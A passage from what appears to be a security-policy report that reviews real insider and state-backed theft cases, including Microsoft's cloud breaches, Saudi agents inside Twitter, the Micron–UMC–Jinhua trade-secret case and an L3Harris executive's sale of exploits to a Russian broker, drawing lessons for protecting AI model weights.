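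Microsoft bore little of this cost itself. In March 2024, it told investors in its *Form 8-K/A* (2024) that the attack was continuing but had not materially affected its operations. A supplier that doesn't pay for most of the damage has less reason to prevent it, which may help explain why an unused test application kept its access for so long.

An AI developer that keeps its weights in a rented data centre is exposed in much the same way. It can vet its staff and guard its laptops, but it still depends on the provider's signing keys, old accounts and support mail. The two cases are only indirect evidence about the threat to weights, since nothing published suggests that either group was looking for AI models. Microsoft found that Storm-0558 had used the key only to access mail, although the security company Wiz concluded that the key could have worked on many other kinds of application.

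At a generous one megabyte each, 60,000 emails come to 60 gigabytes, a small fraction of a model weight file that runs to terabytes. A provider that monitors outgoing data is therefore more likely to notice someone copying the weights than the emails.

### Microsoft's reforms

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, accepted responsibility for every issue the Board had raised and apologised to those affected, in testimony to a congressional committee in June 2024. Smith (2024), in *Microsoft's work to strengthen cybersecurity protection*, said that the company was acting on all 16 recommendations that applied to it. It was moving its signing keys into hardware security modules, devices that can sign a token without releasing the key, and automating the keys' replacement. Part of senior executives' pay would depend on progress in security. Smith also said that the SVR used to withdraw once a victim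 discovered it, but now put in more resources and fought for control.

The reforms are part of the Secure Future Initiative, which Microsoft launched in November 2023. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) reports that by April 2025 the initiative had taken the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months. Rob Joyce, a member of the Board and former NSA director of cybersecurity, wrote in *Cyber Safety Review Board* (April 2024) of "significant effort by Microsoft" to clear out old technology and improve basic security.

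There is some reason to wait for results, because Microsoft has told its employees to prioritize security before. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told employees in 2024 that if they had to choose between security and another priority, they should "Do security." Bill Gates gave almost the same instruction about security and new features in a 2002 email to the whole company, which the Board's review quotes.

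Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026), a July progress report with the company's own latest figures, states that phishing-resistant login protection covered 99.97% of user and device combinations. The company had also removed 1.4 million unused applications, the kind Midnight Blizzard used to reach executives' email. These are large improvements, but Midnight Blizzard needed only one neglected account, so the remaining 0.03% could still matter. Login protection also does little against forged tokens, which bypass the login. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) states that three of the programme's objectives had reached their target, three were close and twelve had made significant progress.

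Outside assessments are less favourable. In March 2026 ProPublica reported that federal reviewers had lacked confidence in their ability to assess the security of GCC High, a Microsoft cloud service for government customers. For years Microsoft had been unable to give them the encryption documentation they wanted. The government approved the service anyway, with a kind of "buyer beware" notice, according to reporting relayed in *On Microsoft's Lousy Cloud Security* (Schneier, 2026). Without that documentation, customers have to rely on Microsoft's assurances, though its absence does not prove that the service is insecure.

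State attackers have also kept exploiting the permissions that applications hold. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (October 2026) described a group that used an AI agent to help compromise the supply chain of ConnectWise, a software company. This let the group abuse application credentials across the systems of Microsoft 365 customers. Because the compromised supplier was ConnectWise, the case is weaker evidence against Microsoft's reforms than a breach of Microsoft's own systems would be.

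A month later, such a breach occurred in Entra, the system that handles logins for Microsoft's business and government customers. *Microsoft admits hackers accessed customers' private data* (Okunytė, 2026) reported that it exposed administrators' emails and metadata about customer organisations. That is much less serious than losing a signing key, though the details could help someone write a convincing message to an administrator.

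## Saudi agents inside Twitter, 2014–2015

Saudi Arabia accessed the private data of Twitter (now X) users through two of the company's employees, whereas the attackers in the Google and Microsoft cases had to break in from outside. In late 2014 and 2015, the employees looked up accounts that criticised the Saudi government. Ahmad Abouammo, who managed Twitter's relations with prominent users in the Middle East, took a luxury watch and $300,000 from an aide to Mohammed bin Salman, now the crown prince. Ali Alzabarah, an engineer, left for Saudi Arabia the day after Twitter questioned him and has not stood trial.

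Abouammo stood trial in San Francisco in 2022, so much of the evidence is public and his lawyers had a chance to challenge it. The trial judge, Edward Chen, reviewed it in a long order that December, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reviewed it again in 2024. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2026) reprints both rulings. Both courts mainly had to decide whether a reasonable jury could have convicted Abouammo, so they resolved doubtful points in the prosecution's favour, and their accounts may make the case look more clear-cut than it was.

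### A contact who began with ordinary requests

Twitter hired Abouammo, a US citizen, in November 2013 as its media partnerships manager for the Middle East and North Africa. His job was to persuade celebrities, community leaders and officials to use Twitter, and to help them with problems. Half of the company's users in the region were in Saudi Arabia, so dealing with powerful Saudis was a normal part of the job.

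In June 2014 Abouammo arranged a tour of Twitter's headquarters for a group of Saudi entrepreneurs, where he met Bader Binasaker, a close adviser to Mohammed bin Salman and the head of the prince's charitable foundation, MiSK. The first requests were harmless. Binasaker asked Twitter to give the prince's account the blue tick that confirmed its owner, and a MiSK employee reported someone for impersonating the prince. Abouammo couldn't approve such requests himself, but Twitter expected him to pass them on.

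Ahmed Almutairi, who ran a Saudi social media company, also got in touch that November. He asked for a fifteen-minute meeting and described himself as an adviser to a "VVIP 1st degree Member of the Saudi Royal Family". Binasaker phoned Abouammo two days before that meeting, and Abouammo contacted Binasaker six days after it and asked to meet in London.

They met there in December 2014, and Binasaker gave Abouammo a Hublot watch, which Abouammo later advertised on Craigslist for $42,000. Twitter's limit for gifts was $100. They also discussed @mujtahidd, an anonymous, widely followed account that posted about alleged corruption and incompetence in the royal family. About a week later, Abouammo opened the account's records in an internal Twitter tool. He opened them again on six more days over the next ten weeks.

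The London meeting came six months after the office tour. Until then, nearly everything Binasaker had asked for was part of Abouammo's job at Twitter, so a colleague would have found it hard to notice that the relationship had changed. Until he saw the watch, Abouammo may have found it hard to notice too.

### The transfers

In January 2015 Binasaker emailed Abouammo a file, "as we discussed in london", containing allegations that @mujtahidd had broken Saudi law by slandering members of the royal family. In February Abouammo looked up the phone number and email address behind the account. He also looked up the email address behind @HSANATT, an account that Binasaker had complained about and Twitter had suspended for impersonating a Saudi official.

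That same month, Binasaker wired $100,000 to a Lebanese bank account that Abouammo had recently opened in his father's name. Abouammo withdrew $15,000 on a visit and moved more of the money to his American bank in transfers of about $10,000, which he labelled "family fund". In March he wrote to Binasaker, "proactive and reactively we will delete evil my brother", and Binasaker replied with a thumbs up.

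Abouammo left Twitter on May 22, 2015, for a job at Amazon, and later started a social media consultancy. In July, Binasaker sent another $100,000 to the Lebanese account and apologised for the delay. Abouammo replied, "Need anything from Twitter?" He could still introduce Saudi contacts to his former colleagues and follow up on their requests. A third $100,000 payment followed in early 2016, this time to the consultancy's account.

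Published totals differ because of that last payment. A summary for federal defence lawyers, *SCOTUS* (2026), gives $300,000, while Star-Telegram's *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee's obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case* (2026), a Reuters report, mentions only two transfers. Judge Chen ordered Abouammo to forfeit $242,000, the combined value of the watch and two transfers. The third transfer has the weakest tie to user data. It arrived more than seven months after Abouammo left Twitter, and he maintained that he was consulting for Binasaker by then. The July transfer also came after he left, but Binasaker's apology for its lateness suggests that Binasaker owed it for something earlier.

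### What each man could see

Abouammo used a tool called Profile Viewer, which let an employee enter a username and see the account's recent activity, email address, phone number and IP address, which identifies an internet connection. Twitter gave partnerships managers the tool to check complaints and verification requests, so Abouammo did not need to steal a password or exploit a flaw to use it.

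Yoel Roth, who had led Twitter's trust and safety department, testified that an email address or phone number could reveal who a user was. A government can also pressure the phone company that issued the number. If a Twitter employee looked up either detail for a critic writing under a false name inside Saudi Arabia, that could be enough to lead to the critic's arrest.

Twitter's rules prohibited employees from passing on this information, and Abouammo had agreed to them when he joined and again when he left, but compliance depended on his honesty. Judge Chen said it was no secret that some employees, including Abouammo, had more access to user data than their work required.

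Alzabarah was a site reliability engineer, who helped keep Twitter running, and he had access to more user data than Abouammo did. He wanted a job in Saudi Arabia. Abouammo introduced him to Binasaker, and Alzabarah sent his CV to Almutairi, whom he met in February 2015. On May 14 he travelled to Washington to see Binasaker, who was visiting with a Saudi royal delegation. A week later, on the day before Abouammo left Twitter, Alzabarah opened the records of @mujtahidd, and he kept opening them until at least September.

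This looks like one source replacing another, and Abouammo's later statement to the FBI that Binasaker was unhappy about his departure is consistent with that. However, the introduction may have been only an attempt to put a job-seeking colleague in touch with a possible employer. Chen called the evidence of a conspiracy among Abouammo, Alzabarah and Almutairi "somewhat of a close call", but he let the conviction on that charge stand.

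The evidence at Abouammo's trial centred on two accounts, @mujtahidd and @HSANATT. The figure of more than 6,000 accounts comes from the criminal complaint and mainly concerns Alzabarah, the engineer, whom Middle East Eye also describes as accused of accessing thousands. No jury has considered that accusation. If the figure is roughly right, Alzabarah was by far the more valuable of the two men to Saudi Arabia, and the public knows much less about him.

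### How Twitter found out

Twitter received a warning in late 2015 that Saudi operatives had groomed Alzabarah, according to a *New York Times* article that the Ninth Circuit summarised. Twitter questioned him that December about his repeated visits to the @mujtahidd account. He and his family fled to Saudi Arabia the next day, and he went to work for MiSK.

By then about seven months had passed since he first opened the account after meeting Binasaker. An internal Twitter system called Guano logged each use of Profile Viewer, and Seth Wilson, who ran one of Twitter's security teams, later used those logs to trace what both men had looked at. Nothing in the two rulings suggests that the logs set off an alarm while either man was looking up accounts. By contrast, the State Department's alarm exposed the Storm-0558 intrusion in about a month.

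An alarm to catch Abouammo's access would have been harder to design. His lawyers pointed out at trial that other Twitter employees had also opened @mujtahidd, as one would expect with a famous account that drew repeated complaints from powerful people. A single visit by a partnerships manager meant little, but a supervisor who was checking might have had reason to ask about visits on seven separate days with no open complaint to explain them.

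The questioning also gave Alzabarah a chance to escape. Twitter could have quietly cut off his access to user data and let the FBI question him first, but it is unclear from the rulings what the company knew at that point or whether investigators were ready to arrest him.

Some evidence suggests that the weaknesses lasted. Peiter Zatko, Twitter's head of security from 2020 to 2022, filed a whistleblower complaint with US authorities in July 2022. He alleged that threats from insiders were "virtually unmonitored", that about half of the company's 10,000 employees could reach live systems and user data, and that Twitter had agents of foreign governments on its payroll. Zatko had a grievance, since he said Twitter had fired him for raising such problems, and he was describing a period years after Alzabarah's escape. He also alleged that engineers worked in systems that kept no logs. If that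 was already true in 2015, Twitter may not know everything Alzabarah saw.

Abouammo's lawyers cited the complaint in asking for a new trial. Chen refused, partly because poor security at Twitter would not have entitled an employee to take the data. Roth had similarly told the jury that "technical access is not authorization."

### An invoice written upstairs

Abouammo was left alone for much longer. In October 2018 the FBI learned that the *Times* was about to publish its article, which would reveal the investigation. The bureau flew two agents from San Francisco to Seattle, where Abouammo was living, and they found him in his driveway the day the article appeared. He immediately asked whether they had come about the article, and he said he felt bad for introducing Alzabarah to Saudi officials.

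Over several hours he told them that Binasaker had repeatedly asked him to look up @mujtahidd. He admitted opening the account but denied passing on any private information. He described the watch as "plasticky and cheap" and worth about $500. He also said that Binasaker had paid him only after he left Twitter, that the $100,000 was for consulting, and that he had an invoice upstairs. About half an hour later he emailed the agents an invoice to MiSK for that amount, which the file's metadata showed he had created while they waited.

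The prosecution needed this behaviour as evidence because, as Chen acknowledged, there was "no direct evidence" that Abouammo had handed over what he looked up. Abouammo and Binasaker had used WhatsApp, which encrypts messages so that only the people in the conversation can read them, and investigators never recovered the contents. The jury had to infer the handover from the order of events: the watch, the file on @mujtahidd, the lookups and the first transfer.

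The defence offered explanations for most of this. It argued that looking into troublesome accounts was Abouammo's job, and that Profile Viewer automatically displayed private details to anyone who opened a profile. The Vibes' *Ex-Twitter worker gets prison time in Saudi spy case* reported that his lawyer conceded he had broken Twitter's rules by not disclosing the gifts, but called them "pocket change" by the standards of Saudi generosity. Ana Carmen Neboisa, a witness who had worked with MiSK for a US–Saudi business council, gave this some support. She had received $20,000 from the foundation when she became a US citizen, and nobody suggested that she had sold secrets.

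Abouammo hid his money under his father's name and a false label, lied to the FBI about the watch, and forged the invoice. He would have had less reason to do any of this if he had thought he was receiving generous presents. He also told the FBI agents that Saudis who gave extravagant gifts expected something in return. He very likely passed on at least some of the data, though nobody but the two men can show which details or when.

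The jury also seems to have had doubts. On August 9, 2022, it convicted him on six of eleven counts: acting as a foreign agent, conspiracy, one count of fraud, two of money laundering, and falsifying a record. It acquitted him of the other five, all for fraud. The fraud conviction concerned his July 2015 exchange with Binasaker, in which he offered more help from Twitter.

### Binasaker and the Saudi state

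Prosecutors charged Abouammo under section 951 of the federal criminal code, which covers people who act in the United States as agents of a foreign government without notifying the Attorney General. They had to prove to a jury beyond a reasonable doubt that he had agreed to work under the "direction or control of a foreign government or official". A conviction for economic espionage requires no such proof.

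On appeal, Abouammo argued that Binasaker held no public office. MiSK was formally a non-governmental organisation, and UNESCO recognised it as one. But in May 2015 Binasaker had applied for a visa reserved for official travellers, listing his occupation as "government" and his employer as "Royal Court". His email address used the domain of the prince's private office. Kristin Diwan, the prosecution's expert on Saudi Arabia, testified that power there comes from closeness to the ruler, so a job title would be a poor guide to whom Binasaker represented.

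The Ninth Circuit concluded that his title didn't matter because "he was acting for the Kingdom, and Abouammo knew this". Abouammo had told colleagues at Twitter that he was working with "His Majesty's team", and he told the FBI that "mounting pressure" from contacts in the Saudi government was one reason he left the company.

Abouammo's case therefore belongs in both the directed and paid-for grades. The evidence is better than for Aurora or Storm-0558, where the public has to rely heavily on the choice of victims or on officials' conclusions. In Abouammo's case, a named man with a known patron emailed a file on the target and wired the money. But neither ruling traces the money to a government account or cites an order from Mohammed bin Salman.

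The evidence against Alzabarah is weaker than the evidence against Abouammo. A grand jury indicted both men and Almutairi in November 2019, but neither Alzabarah nor Almutairi has faced the charges in court. The two rulings mention no payments to Alzabarah like the ones Abouammo received. Even so, his meeting with Binasaker, the lookups a week later, his flight and his job at MiSK make it most likely that he acted under Saudi direction.

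### A cheap way in

Saudi Arabia is not usually counted among the leading cyber powers, and it didn't need to be one for this operation. The known cost of Abouammo was $342,000, including the watch and the doubtful third transfer, which is a large sum for one employee but a small one for a government. Abouammo also brought in Alzabarah, who had wider access and could perhaps be won over with the prospect of a job back in Saudi Arabia.

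The Saudis might have had to pay more for something an employee knew was closely guarded. Profile Viewer was an everyday tool, and Abouammo could read a phone number off a screen and send it in a message. He did not have to copy files out of the company, as Linwei Ding was later accused of doing at Google. Model weights are far too large to send in a message. Records of people's conversations with a chatbot are much more like what the two men looked up.

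Saudi Arabia wanted that data to silence people. It was not after Twitter's software, and the data would have been almost useless to a rival company. Mohammed bin Salman's circle had seen Twitter help spread the Arab Spring uprisings of 2010 and 2011, and prosecutors argued that control of social media had become one of the prince's central goals.

At Abouammo's sentencing, a woman testified about her brother, a Red Cross humanitarian worker in Saudi Arabia who had satirised the government on Twitter. She said the authorities had detained him because of his account, held him in solitary confinement, and tortured him with beatings and electric shocks. He has since disappeared. The Ninth Circuit did not state that Abouammo or Alzabarah had looked up his account, so his case is evidence of what exposure could lead to, but it does not prove that their lookups led to his detention.

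### The sentence and the Supreme Court

In December 2022 Chen sentenced Abouammo to 42 months in prison. Federal guidelines suggested 70 to 87 months, and prosecutors sought just over seven years to deter others in the industry, according to Dawn's *Ex-Twitter worker gets 3.5-year US prison term for spying for Saudi Arabia*. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Twitter Employee Sentenced To 42 Months In Federal Prison* reports that Chen called exposing dissidents' information "a serious offense" and considered the co-defendant who had fled even more culpable.

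The Ninth Circuit upheld the convictions in December 2024 but threw out the sentence because Chen had used an outdated measure to calculate the victims' loss, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Twitter Staffer Gets Sentence Thrown Out in Saudi Spying Case* (2024). The U.S. Department of Justice's case page, *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*, lists a re-sentencing hearing for June 26, 2025. Abouammo left prison that month while his appeal was still pending.

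He then asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. According to its docket for *Ahmad Abouammo, Petitioner v. United States* (2025), the Court agreed in December 2025 to consider only whether prosecutors could try him in San Francisco for forging an invoice in Seattle. The Ninth Circuit had allowed it because the investigation he meant to obstruct was based in San Francisco and he had sent the invoice to agents from that city.

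On June 11, 2026, the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that a defendant charged with this offence "must be tried in the district where the falsification occurred", as Courthouse News' *Feds lose Supreme Court duel over Twitter-era obstruction probe* reported. The invoice's effect on investigators in California was not an element of the crime, so it could not determine where the trial took place.

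The justices overturned only the falsification conviction, and only because of where the trial was held. They did not consider whether Abouammo forged the invoice or worked for Saudi Arabia, and they were not reviewing his convictions for acting as a foreign agent, conspiracy, fraud and money laundering. They sent the case back to the Ninth Circuit.

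## Micron's memory-chip designs and a Chinese state-backed rival, 2015–2024

Micron is the only US maker of DRAM memory chips. In 2015 and 2016, engineers left its Taiwanese subsidiary for UMC, a Taiwanese company, and took confidential files on how Micron made its chips. UMC was developing DRAM for Fujian Jinhua, a new company owned by the Chinese state. UMC later pleaded guilty to trade secret theft, but a US judge acquitted Jinhua.

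DRAM is the working memory of computers and phones, and Micron made 20 to 25 percent of the world's supply. China had declared DRAM a national priority because its electronics makers had to buy the chips from abroad, and the few companies that could make them guarded their methods closely.

Much of the detail comes from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* of September 2018, which gives only the prosecution's side. UMC admitted some of the same facts when it pleaded guilty, so those are more certain.

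### From Micron to UMC to Jinhua

Chen Zhengkun, also known as Stephen Chen, was president of Micron's Taiwanese subsidiary and ran the factory that made its 25-nanometre DRAM. (Smaller nanometre figures denote newer generations of chip technology.) He resigned in July 2015 and joined UMC as a senior vice president that September. UMC made logic chips, which process data, to other companies' designs, and it had no advanced DRAM technology.

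In January 2016 Chen helped negotiate an agreement between UMC and Jinhua. UMC would develop the technology, and Jinhua would pay for the equipment, pay UMC as the work progressed, and mass-produce the chips. The two companies would jointly own the results. Jinhua was formally established the next month with government funding. Its main shareholders were two state-owned enterprises. Taiwan's economics ministry approved the agreement in April.

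The contract was therefore ordinary and open. But UMC had promised a technology it did not have, and Chen was recruiting people from his old company who knew how to make it.

One of them, J.T. Ho (He Jianting), left Micron in October 2015, allegedly with files on several generations of DRAM. Another, Kenny Wang (Wang Yungming), stayed until April 2016 and, according to the indictment, spent his last months there sending Ho confidential details through personal email and the messaging app LINE. In the weeks before he left, Wang downloaded more than 900 files, copied them to USB drives and a personal Google account, and ran a clean-up program on his laptop to hide what he had done. He told Micron he was going to work for his family's business and signed a declaration that he had kept nothing, then went straight to UMC.

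UMC's own IT department was the first known to notice the theft when it found Micron's material on Ho's work computer, according to facts UMC admitted in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Taiwan Company Pleads Guilty to Trade Secret Theft in Criminal Case*. Chen then approved two "off network" laptops that let staff open the files without the IT department noticing. Chen was the executive who had negotiated the Jinhua contract, so his help in hiding the theft is strong evidence that it was more than a private venture by two engineers.

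In February 2017 Taiwanese investigators searched UMC's offices and the homes of Ho and Wang. The two men asked a colleague to hide papers, USB drives, a phone and a laptop. The investigators recovered only one of the off-network laptops because someone had wiped and hidden the other. Chen became president of Jinhua that same month.

The searches came sixteen months after Ho left Micron and ten months after Wang did. Micron may have suspected something earlier, but the indictment gives no date for that.

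### What the files contained

A competitor can buy a memory chip, cut it open and study its structure under a microscope, but working out how the factory made it is much harder. The indictment lists seven documents that would have helped with this, and counts the entire manufacturing process as an eighth trade secret.

| Documents | What they contained |
|---|---|
| Three "process travelers" of 233, 302 and 360 pages | The full manufacturing sequence, with specifications, for the 25nm chip and the two generations after it |
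| A 260-page process summary | How the newest process differed from earlier ones, and why Micron had made each change |
| Two spreadsheets on implantation | Settings for adding impurities to silicon to make each type of transistor, and data for the software that tracked those steps |
| One spreadsheet of design rules | The distances to leave between parts of a chip so that they don't interfere with each other |

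The best evidence that Micron's files were used concerns the design rules. In July or August 2016, Wang downloaded Micron's spreadsheet from his Google account and gave figures from it to a UMC colleague for UMC's own design rules. Taiwanese prosecutors said another employee, Rong Leh-tian, had told him to do this. The purpose was to shorten development, according to a court statement reported in Air Freight News' *Engineers found guilty of stealing Micron secrets for China*.

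UMC admitted that Wang had used one file in this way. There is less evidence about whether anyone used the hundreds of other files. US prosecutors also alleged that UMC and Jinhua had put Micron's process details into five patents and a patent application, all naming Ho as an inventor. They dropped the patent allegations against UMC as part of its plea, according to UMC's own statement in EMSNow's *UMC and US Department of Justice reach Plea Agreement*.

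### How prosecutors reached $8.75 billion

The indictment valued the secrets at between $400 million and $8.75 billion to UMC and Jinhua, including the research and other costs they avoided by not developing the technology themselves. This range was not an estimate of Micron's losses.

The law on economic espionage supports this method, because it allows a court to fine a company up to three times the value of the secret to that company, including the costs the company avoided. Three times $8.75 billion is $26.25 billion, which is consistent with the maximum fine of "more than $20 billion" given in the U.S. Department of Justice's *PRC State-Owned Company, Taiwan Company, and Three Individuals Charged With Economic Espionage*.

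The top of the range is about 22 times the bottom, and the indictment includes no calculation that explains the gap. The true value presumably depends on how much of Micron's research UMC would have had to repeat. UMC was eventually fined $60 million, 15 percent of the lowest figure, and prosecutors dropped their claim about damages when the company pleaded guilty. The higher figure still spread widely. President Trump told the United Nations in 2019 that the stolen designs were worth "up to $8.7 billion", according to Daily Journal's *Chinese chipmaker acquitted of economic espionage* (2024).

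Avoided costs are also a poor guide to a thief's gain if the thief can't use the secret. Estimates that value a model's weights at the cost of training it have the same problem, though probably less so, because weights are much closer to a finished product.

### The export ban

Jinhua could not have made the chips from documents alone. A process traveler lists the steps in order, but a factory also needs specialised machines to carry them out and engineers to keep the machines working. Many of the machines came from the United States. In October 2016, Chen and others from UMC and Jinhua visited three American suppliers, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA-Tencor. The mayors of two Chinese cities, Jinjiang and Quanzhou, went with them.

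On October 30, 2018, the US government cut off this supply by putting Jinhua on the Entity List, a list of foreign organisations under special export restrictions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of an Entity to the Entity List* (2018) required a licence to supply Jinhua with anything covered by US export rules, and officials would normally refuse one. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Addition of Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit Company, Ltd* said that Jinhua was close to large-scale production, probably with American technology, and threatened the long-term survival of US companies that supplied memory for military systems.

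Jinhua's $6 billion plant was within months of full production at the time, according to *Chinese chipmaker cleared in US criminal trade secrets case*, a Bloomberg report carried by Air Freight News. The ban stopped the company from buying chipmaking equipment, and American and European suppliers and engineers left Jinjiang. Jinhua later argued that the ban threatened its existence.

Jinhua survived and eventually made DRAM. TrendForce, a market research firm, reported that it made small batches of low-grade chips for consumer electronics with support from the Chinese technology company Huawei. Tom's Hardware reported in *Chinese DDR4 producers are undercutting South Korean rivals pricing by 50 percent* that Jinhua had since increased production despite the sanctions.

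In October 2025 the chip analysis company TechInsights described one of these products in *JHICC CA4S8G16V 8Gb DDR4 Memory Functional Analysis*. Jinhua made it with a 25nm process, the same generation that Chen's factory was making for Micron in 2015. That puts Jinhua roughly ten years behind, though nanometre labels aren't exactly comparable between companies. The shared label doesn't show that Jinhua used Micron's design. Chen had announced in 2016 that UMC had transferred its DRAM technology to Jinhua, but the indictment describes that technology as a 25nm chip in one passage and a 32nm design in another.

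Another Chinese company, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), did much better than Jinhua, which was also founded in 2016. CXMT had 10 percent of the world DRAM market in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Chinese memory chipmaker narrows gap to global top three* (Zhang, 2026). Liu (2026) described it as widely regarded as the only Chinese DRAM maker to have reached mass production. So Jinhua, which allegedly had Micron's files, did not give China its large DRAM industry. This is not a fair test of how useful the files were, because the ban hit Jinhua just as it was about to start production, but it does suggest that losing access to the machines hurt Jinhua more than the files helped it.

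A state that stole model weights would face a much smaller obstacle, since it would need servers rather than a factory. Export controls on AI chips could limit how many copies of the model it ran at once, but probably wouldn't stop it from running the model. The Micron files are more like stolen training methods than stolen weights.

### The prosecutions

The Justice Department unsealed its indictment on November 1, 2018, two days after the export ban took effect. It charged UMC, Jinhua, Chen, Ho and Wang with conspiracy to commit economic espionage, among other crimes.

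Taiwan's courts moved faster. In a first-instance ruling in June 2020, a district court in Taichung sentenced three UMC employees to between four and a half and six and a half years in prison and fined UMC NT$100 million, about US$3 million, according to Wccftech's *Micron (NASDAQ: MU) Finds Vindication*. The court found that Ho had drawn salaries from UMC and Jinhua at the same time and that he intended the technology to be used in mainland China.

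That October, UMC pleaded guilty in San Francisco to one count of receiving and possessing a stolen trade secret. It paid a $60 million fine, accepted three years of probation, and agreed to help prosecute Jinhua. In return, prosecutors dropped the espionage and conspiracy charges against it. The fine was then the second largest in a US criminal trade secret case.

Micron had sued both companies in December 2017. It settled with Jinhua in December 2023, and each side dropped all claims against the other. The settlement is weak evidence about the merits of Micron's case, because Micron had other reasons to settle. China had barred its chips from critical infrastructure that May, and Micron had since promised to invest another 4.3 billion yuan in its Chinese packaging plant.

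Judge Maxine Chesney tried Jinhua without a jury. On February 27, 2024, she acquitted the company of all three charges: conspiracy to commit economic espionage, conspiracy to steal trade secrets, and economic espionage. Jinhua welcomed the verdict (Xu, 2024, *Chinese Chipmaker Fujian Jinhua Is Cleared of IP Theft by US Court*).

Chesney concluded that prosecutors had failed to prove that Jinhua misappropriated Micron's data, Bloomberg reported. According to the Daily Journal, she ruled orally, and her one-page written order doesn't include her reasons. The order therefore doesn't show whether she doubted that Micron's data had reached Jinhua, that Jinhua knew it was stolen, or something else. The acquittal is compatible with UMC's guilty plea, which covered only UMC's own conduct.

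Chen, Ho and Wang, the three people who could have said the most about this, never appeared in court. The United States issued warrants for them in 2020 but has no extradition treaty with Taiwan or China. Chen's testimony would have been especially important because he had worked for both companies.

The Chinese state owned and funded Jinhua, and Jinhua paid UMC for DRAM technology. That amounts to paying for theft only if Jinhua knew the technology was stolen. Prosecutors could prove only the lowest grade of state link, in which the state benefits from the theft. Ho's second salary and Chen's move to Jinhua give some reason to suspect a closer link. If UMC's account is right, Chen had approved the laptops that hid the files, so from February 2017 Jinhua had a president who knew about the theft. No comparable evidence shows that any official outside the company knew. The mayors' trip to California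 shows that they supported Jinhua's plans, but not that they knew about the files.

### Pangang and the problem of the middleman

The case against the state-owned Pangang Group over DuPont's pigment process took even longer. Prosecutors charged the companies in 2012. They first tried to deliver the summons through a US affiliate, but the court ruled that this was not enough under the rules at the time. This helped prompt a change in the federal rules in 2016. Pangang then claimed the immunity that foreign states have from prosecution, and the Ninth Circuit rejected the claim in 2021 and again in 2025, as Sidley recounts.

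Pangang's lawyers told Todd (2026), in *Litigators of the Week*, that at trial they had chosen not to challenge much of the evidence that Walter Liew had stolen DuPont's secrets. They argued instead that Liew had repeatedly told Pangang he could lawfully sell the technology, and that Pangang had believed him.

The government dropped the charges four days into a trial scheduled to last a month. Pangang's lawyers suggested that the reasons might be rulings that had limited the prosecution's evidence, weaknesses exposed in the first cross-examinations, and the age of the case. The lawyers have an obvious interest in presenting the outcome as a vindication. Former prosecutors called such a late withdrawal exceptionally rare, according to Daily Journal's *DOJ's midtrial exit from Pangang case raises questions, former prosecutors say* (2026).

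In both cases the supplier was convicted or pleaded guilty, and the state-owned customer was not. Using a supplier makes it easier for the customer to deny knowledge, since it can say it paid for expertise that it assumed was legitimate. This may be true. Liew had good reason to hide the theft from Pangang, and UMC had good reason to tell Jinhua that it had developed the technology itself. But a customer that wanted stolen technology would also have good reason not to ask questions. Prosecutors would need internal messages or witnesses to show whether the customer was deceived or wanted stolen technology, and most of that evidence is probably in China.

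Intent can be hard to prove even when the defendant is an individual in the United States. A jury convicted the former Google engineer Linwei Ding of economic espionage, but in August 2026 a judge acquitted him because prosecutors had not proved that he intended to benefit the Chinese government (Miller, 2026, *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction*).

The US government could restrict exports to Jinhua without proving any of this. A committee of officials could add the company to the Entity List by majority vote if it had "reasonable cause to believe" that Jinhua posed a significant risk to national security. The ban took effect more than five years before Chesney acquitted Jinhua, and had already done much of its damage to the company by then.

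## Hacking tools sold to a Russian broker, 2022–2025

Between 2022 and 2025, Peter Williams, an executive at the US defence contractor L3Harris, stole eight hacking tools and sold them for cryptocurrency to Operation Zero, a Russian company that resells such tools. Operation Zero says its customers include the Russian government. A buyer could use the tools almost at once, whereas Micron's files were of little use without a factory.

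The tools were exploits or parts of exploits. An exploit is code that uses a flaw in software to break into a device or take control of it. The most valuable exploits use zero-days, which are flaws without a fix, like the Internet Explorer flaw used in Operation Aurora. Finding such a flaw and writing code that uses it reliably takes rare skill, but running the finished code takes much less skill.

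This makes an exploit more like model weights than like a chip design. The expensive work is over by the time of the theft, and the result works for whoever holds it. But an exploit is far smaller than a frontier model's weights, and it can quickly become worthless if the software's maker fixes the flaw. Nobody can disable a stolen model this way. It will still run as well in five years, although newer models will have overtaken it.

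### A manager with access to everything

Williams worked for Trenchant, the L3Harris unit that builds exploits for the US government and its close allies. L3Harris created it in 2018 by merging two Australian companies. One of them, Azimuth Security, had made the tool the FBI used to unlock a dead terrorist's iPhone in 2016, according to Zetter Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*, which draws on the court papers.

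Williams, an Australian, had worked for his country's signals intelligence agency. He moved to Trenchant's Washington office in July 2023 and became general manager in October 2024. He had "super user" access to the company's secure network, so he could see every tool on it and the logs of everyone's activity.

Trenchant kept its code on an air-gapped network, one with no internet connection, so that hackers could not reach it remotely. Williams copied tools from the network onto a portable hard drive in Sydney and Washington, moved them to a personal computer and removed anything that pointed to him or the company, as Zetter Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* describes. He then sent them to the buyer in encrypted form.

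A company that monitored only its outgoing internet traffic would have missed this theft. Model weights could be stolen the same way, since a portable drive can hold several terabytes. But copying that much could take hours, and few employees have any reason to plug a drive into the servers that hold the weights.

### The contracts

Williams opened an anonymous email account in April 2022 under the name "John Taylor" and wrote to Operation Zero himself, whereas Bader Binasaker had spent months cultivating Ahmad Abouammo at Twitter. Prosecutors said Williams chose the company because it paid the highest prices on the open market. It is unclear whether Operation Zero knew who he was or that he was stealing from his employer.

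Williams signed a separate contract for each tool. The first was for about $240,000, and the largest, from December 2023, was for $2 million. The court papers describe the larger sum as consistent with a reward the buyer had advertised that September. In a post on X that month, Operation Zero raised the prices it offered for some mobile phone exploits to between $200,000 and $20 million, according to Zetter Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025).

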